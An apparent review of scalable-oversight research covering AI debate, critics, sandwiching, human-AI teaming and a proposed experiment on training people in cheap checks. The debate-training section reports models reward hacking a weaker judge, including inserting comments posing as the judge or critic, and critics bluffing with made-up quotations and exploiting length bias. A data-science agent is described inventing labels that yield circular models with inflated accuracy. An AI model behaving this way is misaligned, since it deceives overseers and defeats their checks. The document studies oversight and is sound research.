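The judges in the debate group started at 41% accuracy, so they would have improved to about 50% even if the debate had only left them guessing. So the experiment is better evidence that debate weakens mistaken beliefs than that it helps people see which side is right. The consultancy group started ten points higher and had fewer mistakes to correct. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final accuracy is also small enough to be due to chance.

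Another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, again not clearly better than guessing.

Judges were right more often when they were confident. Among people who judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those in which the judge was at least 75% confident. An overseer who collects verdicts from several people could act on the confident ones and have the others checked more closely.

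### When a critic helps an AI judge

Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, and most of the models gained little. Many were already accurate at the start, probably because the facts were in their training data. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

When the researchers instructed the models to hold a mistaken belief, debate seldom corrected it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under those instructions rose from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. The researchers also told the models to change their view if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so the conflicting instructions may partly explain why the mistaken beliefs persisted.

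Elasky and colleagues investigated when debate helps an AI judge. Their judges could see the whole problem, which was either a programming task or an abstract visual puzzle. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed and why. The judge then decided whether the solution was right. The score gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything.

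The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem for itself, in a review of its correct verdicts.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
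| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge verified what the critic said. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism as if it were testimony. A judge who does that is again weighing one source's word against another's. If the critic names an input on which the program fails, the judge can trace the program on that input to check the claim.

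Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the gain for the larger Qwen pair dropped from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. In the three pairs that gained, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected few additional correct ones. The critic's first statement produced nearly all of this improvement, and further rounds made no measurable difference. On the programming tasks, a second consultant didn't produce the same benefit as a critic.

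An overseer can test for both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic. The critic should classify solutions better than the judge does alone, and the judge's explanations should show that it checked the criticism.

### Panels of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people, partly by regrouping answers they had already collected. Majority votes were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest figure for people in any condition. But individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, so majority voting added about one point and weighting by confidence added about four.

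Discussion didn't help people much. Judges who talked over a debate in groups went from 63.0% accuracy to 62.2%. People who discussed it with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

Panels of AI judges did no better with seven members than with three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Copies in the minority often gave in to the majority. When they didn't have to agree, a lone copy abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time but corrected a wrong one only 17.7% of the time.

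When mixed panels of seven judges drawn from different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This fits the evidence that copies of a model share its errors. But the judges in the mixed panels also played characters with different backgrounds, so we can't tell from this study whether the improvement came from the models or the characters.

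### Using debate in training

None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described so far trained the debaters, although Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In one version, the model wrote solutions and earned a reward when the judge accepted them. In the other, the model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

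Without a critic, the judge accepted more and more solutions while fewer of them were right. The model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. It began adding comments to its solutions, written as if they came from the judge or the critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so almost every time.

The judge stayed accurate much longer with a critic. The model's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy then stayed near its peak, which matters more because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

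The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials, its criticisms grew steadily longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting each criticism to between 50 and 150 words, though a short limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error. They report that Wells and colleagues also found in 2026 that training made solutions more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

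Incentives could override both good and bad instructions. In one set of instructions, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it got more reward for attacking them, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. When they told the solver to give wrong answers, it learned to ignore this instruction because it could win more easily with correct solutions.

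When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered, the critic behaved worse, bluffing and making up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply kept the judge accurate for longer. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from further rounds, but their critics had not been trained with rewards for fooling a judge.

The task made it harder to settle a debate by finding one flaw, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and faulty reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Even after confirming a mistake, the judge might have to solve the problem to reach a verdict. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic. The critic learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth.

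## Testing non-experts against an expert answer key

Kenton and colleagues could tell when their AI judge was wrong only because they had the correct answers. Sandwiching experiments also use an answer key, but to test people. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, proposed the design in 2021. It is called sandwiching because the AI knows more about the task than the non-experts who work with it, but less than the experts who score the result.

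### How sandwiching works

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a full experiment like this:

1. Researchers choose a task that experts can do. The AI should have most of the knowledge it needs, but not use it reliably.
2. Non-experts work with the AI, using whatever method of oversight the researchers want to test. They get no help from experts, not even anything experts have already written.
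3. The non-experts stop when they are convinced that the AI is doing the task well.
4. Experts score the result and compare it with what the AI achieves under their own supervision.
5. The researchers improve the method and start again.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get good medical advice from a language model. The model was trained on more research than any doctor has read, along with a lot of outdated and mistaken writing. The group might accept only answers that the model gives repeatedly and with consistent reasons. Doctors would then score the advice.

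The doctors hold back their answers until the end. Otherwise the group could adjust its method until its advice matched theirs, and the test wouldn't show whether the method works when there are no doctors to ask. A successful method would let non-experts do as well as experts on the first attempt and give them good reason to believe they had. If it kept working on many tasks and with more capable models, developers would have some reason to rely on it where no expert can score the result.

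Testing non-experts against an expert answer key requires questions that experts can already answer, so applying the results to questions experts can't answer is extrapolation. The AI in these tests is also usually trying to help, and someone who learns to catch its mistakes may not be able to catch a source that chooses falsehoods they can't check. Bowman and colleagues note that debate partly avoids this problem, since one debater has to argue for the wrong answer.

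The task can be writing product requirements instead of answering exam questions. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-experts are users who want a piece of software but can't fully describe it or verify the result. They guide a model as it writes the requirements.

### The first demonstration

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with a chat assistant and two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU, came largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The other, QuALITY, was about stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they couldn't finish the story, but the assistant had the full text.

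Five people worked on each set and answered 100 questions with the assistant, then 100 others without it. The table shows the percentage they got right.

| | Exam questions | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Assistant alone, with the best instructions tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Combined answer of four people, no assistant | 66.0 | 50.0 |
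| Combined answer of four people with the assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant scored about 10 points higher than the assistant alone on both sets. The largest gain over unaided people was 36 points, for the combined answers about stories.

The results include only four of the five people in each group. Without help, the fifth person answered 84% of the questions correctly in the exam group and 89% in the story group. Both did better than the assistant, so they were not non-experts in the required sense. Leaving them out was reasonable, but it removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

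Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not. Bowman and colleagues did this so that people could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. The feedback doesn't seem to have inflated the scores much, because accuracy with the assistant rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves.

### How participants tested the assistant

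Many of the participants' methods were checks that took little effort. On the exam questions, they asked the assistant whether each option was true or false, clearing the conversation in between. They also asked for facts and definitions before showing the assistant the whole question. One participant said this kept them from believing a false answer the assistant might have offered. Participants learned to trust the assistant's facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

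With the stories, participants asked the assistant for a quotation that contained the answer. When it only paraphrased, they searched the story for an unusual term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun", and read the passage around it. The assistant was least reliable on questions of interpretation, where no single passage could settle the answer.

Participants using these methods still made many confident mistakes. On the exam questions, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy only from 57% to 75%. Participants sometimes accepted plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little about the subject to test them.

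The combined answers were worse in this respect. They reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. About 16 of the 22 mistakes on the exam had 99% confidence, as did about 11 of the 14 mistakes on the stories. An overseer who rechecked only the doubtful answers would have missed most of the mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues probably contributed to this by multiplying the four people's stated probabilities as if each judgement were independent. All four had questioned the same assistant, so if it misled one of them, it could easily mislead the others.

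### When the AI is well ahead

Bowman's participants did better than many people who work with an AI that outperforms them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. When the AI was better than the people, combining them gave worse results than using the AI alone.

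One team in the review by Vaccaro and colleagues ran the same experiment with hotel reviews, satellite images and pictures of birds. When judging which hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to overrule the AI. If so, an overseer's judgement is least useful when the source knows much more than they do. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

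In nearly all these experiments, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision. Bowman's participants exchanged an average of 11 messages with the assistant on each exam question, which may be why they could do better than the assistant alone.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on nine sets of questions. The table shows the percentage each got right.

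| Questions | Majority of participants | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 69.4 | 86.7 |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 61.1 | 80.6 |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BIG-Bench) | 29.7 | 61.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3 | 68.2 |
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5 | 19.3 |
| Spotting deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3 | 81.7 |
| Spotting deception (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2 | 57.8 |
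| Spotting deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3 | 81.7 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 81.7 | 98.3 |

Without the last set, where it was almost perfect, the model was right 68.9% of the time and people 49.9%, a gap of 19 points. People did better only on Hidden Agenda, by one question out of 60.

People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a referee who always knew which to believe could have reached about 78% accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried to identify those questions by comparing the model's confidence with the people's, but this raised accuracy only to 69.3%. On the deception questions, the model's confidence predicted whether it was right no better than chance.

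### Two kinds of help

Xu and colleagues then tested two kinds of help on 191 questions where the model was least confident. They reserved some of these for tuning and reported results for the other 122.

In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. When these gains are weighted by how often the model was right, about two-thirds of the overall improvement comes from questions where people only had to agree with it. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

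In the second, the model split each question into about nine smaller ones, gave people the 20% it was least sure of, and then combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on stories, 18 on Humanity's Last Exam and 10 on fact-lookup questions, but fell by 41.7 points on graduate-level science. These figures come from very few questions. For example, the least confident tenth of the science set contains only about 15.

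Splitting the questions didn't help people detect deception at all. When the model was given a conversation in which an AI might have been hiding something, it wrote smaller questions about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. If a source divides up the work and leaves out the check for a problem, the people doing the parts won't catch it.

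Xu and colleagues think the first kind of help made people rely too much on the model. They contrast it with the second kind, where they say people did not see the model's answers. But in describing their method, they say people did see its proposed answers to the smaller questions. Until they resolve this contradiction, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of seeing the answers.

### Showing people a contradiction

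Suppose a language model generates the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with an explanation that lists populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. By those figures, Brazil's share is just under half, so anyone who can divide can see that the claim conflicts with the explanation.

This question was one of 12 in a 308-person experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Participants answered questions with two options, such as yes or no, after reading a response from an AI that was wrong half the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was self-contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent.

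So people noticed contradictions, but most still accepted the wrong answer. They accepted 73% of wrong answers that came with no explanation, so a contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of the explanation. The contradictions in Kim and colleagues' study also arose naturally in three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

Links to sources were more useful than explanations. When there was no explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Explanations without links raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. Those who did spent about twice as long on the question. When the AI was wrong, they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. Some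 of that difference may be because more careful people open more links.

In an earlier study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to answer questions with ChatGPT, then to try again using follow-up prompts such as "I think you are wrong." Participants kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Questioning a source can therefore make an overseer more confident without making them more accurate.

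### How experts and novices review an agent's work

A yes-or-no answer is much easier to review than a finished piece of work. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use an AI agent for a data-science task that a company had given to job applicants. The professionals had 30 minutes to build a program that predicts which employees will leave. The instructions warned that the data didn't record who had left.

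When left to itself, the agent usually invented the missing information from other columns, then used the same columns to predict it. For example, if it marked everyone who works long hours as having left, a program that looks at working hours would predict the departures almost perfectly without learning anything about who really leaves. This is why the reported accuracy of the agent's programs was about 90% or more.

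Fifteen participants got as far as building a model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 people noticed it, even though four of them were among the study's eight data science experts.

Experts were more likely to break up the task, question the agent's assumptions and tell it what to change. Novices more often pasted in the instructions and skimmed the result. Novices' work was about 15 percentage points more complete, but experts scored 51% on questions about what they had built, compared with 22% for novices. Three of the eight experts still scored zero, and Ma and colleagues describe the experts who understood little as very hands-off.

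Two participants asked AI to check their work. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked whether the work met all the requirements. Both participants finished every part of the task, but neither found the flaw. Asking about the requirements couldn't have exposed it, because a circular model can contain every required part.

Participants also reviewed a different report without AI. More than half noticed most of the mistakes visible in the text alone, but almost nobody noticed those that required comparing a claim with its evidence. One passage gave correlations of about −0.005, which means practically no relationship, then explained what a negative relationship would mean. None of the 20 people caught it. A reader needs to know only that correlations run from −1 to 1 to see the problem, so people may fail to make a simple check even when they easily could.

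The study was small, and Ma and colleagues present its findings as hypotheses, but it suggests that telling people where to look could help. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this with experts. Siemens factory workers inspected pictures of electronic products alongside an AI's quality score, and some also saw coloured areas that the AI had flagged as possible defects. Those workers overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong scores, compared with 86.4% for the others, without taking longer than about five seconds per picture.

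Radiologists who got the same kind of help with chest X-rays became more accurate overall, but overruled slightly fewer of the AI's mistakes, 50.8% compared with 57.7%. A shadow on an X-ray is harder to judge than a fault in a product, because the factory workers had a picture of a faultless product for comparison and could often see whether there was a fault once they knew where to look.

### An experiment on cheap checks

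None of these experiments isolates the effect of an overseer using rough estimates or consistency checks. Bowman's participants chose their own methods and mixed several. Kim and colleagues didn't teach anyone to look for contradictions. Carro and colleagues gave their judges an opponent's arguments, which can persuade people as well as give them something to check. The reference-number experiments by Barrio and colleagues come closer, because helpful comparisons made readers better at detecting altered figures, but those readers weren't choosing between two sources.

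A theoretical paper shows why it matters how well people carry out the checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes a person who accepts a claim only after it passes a series of small checks. Suppose each check, done properly, would expose a false claim half the time, and the person does it properly with probability c. The chance that a false claim passes n checks is then at most

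[1 − c × (1 − 0.5)]ⁿ

while a true claim can be sure of passing only with probability cⁿ, even if the source answers every question well. With five perfect checks, a false claim passes at most 3% of the time and a true one always passes. If c is 0.9, the first figure rises only to 5%, but as many as 41% of true claims may fail. The paper has no human data, so it can't supply a realistic value of c.

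An experiment could measure both c and the benefit of the checks:

1. Write questions with two rival numerical answers, one of them right, each with a page of supporting argument. The wrong answer differs from the right one by a factor of 2, 10 or 100.
2. Randomly assign non-experts to one of three groups. One gets an hour's training in rough estimates and consistency checks, one gets an hour on careful reading in general, and one gets no training.
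3. In half the questions, both arguments come from sources who are trying to be right. In the other half, the source defending the wrong answer is trying to mislead, and has seen the training material.
4. Ask each judge to choose an answer and state their confidence. Record how long they take, which checks they run and whether they run them correctly.
5. Keep the correct answers from the judges until everyone has finished.

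The second group is there because any training may make people try harder. Making judges choose between the sources also keeps general suspicion from improving their scores, since someone who distrusts both still has to pick one. The researchers should record the checks as judges make them instead of asking about them afterwards. In Ma and colleagues' study, seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the work than they had said they would be.

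Varying the size of the error can help show whether training works because of the estimates. Rough estimates can rarely distinguish between rival claims that differ by a factor of 2, so if the estimates are responsible, training should help much more with larger errors. If it helped equally at every size, that would suggest another cause, such as the consistency checks or extra effort.

Some of the right answers should include a harmless error, such as a wrong date. Judges who have just learned to look for errors may reject an answer for a mistake that doesn't make it wrong. If only the wrong answers contained errors, this habit would look like skill.

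Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% takes about 350 decisions per group, with the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of finding a real effect. If each judge answers 12 questions, two for every combination of error size and type of source, testing each combination separately takes about 180 judges per group, or 540 in all. Carro and colleagues recruited nearly as many.

Trained judges will probably take longer, so some untrained judges should get the same extra time. If these untrained judges do as well as the trained ones by rereading the arguments for three more minutes, the hour of training was unnecessary.
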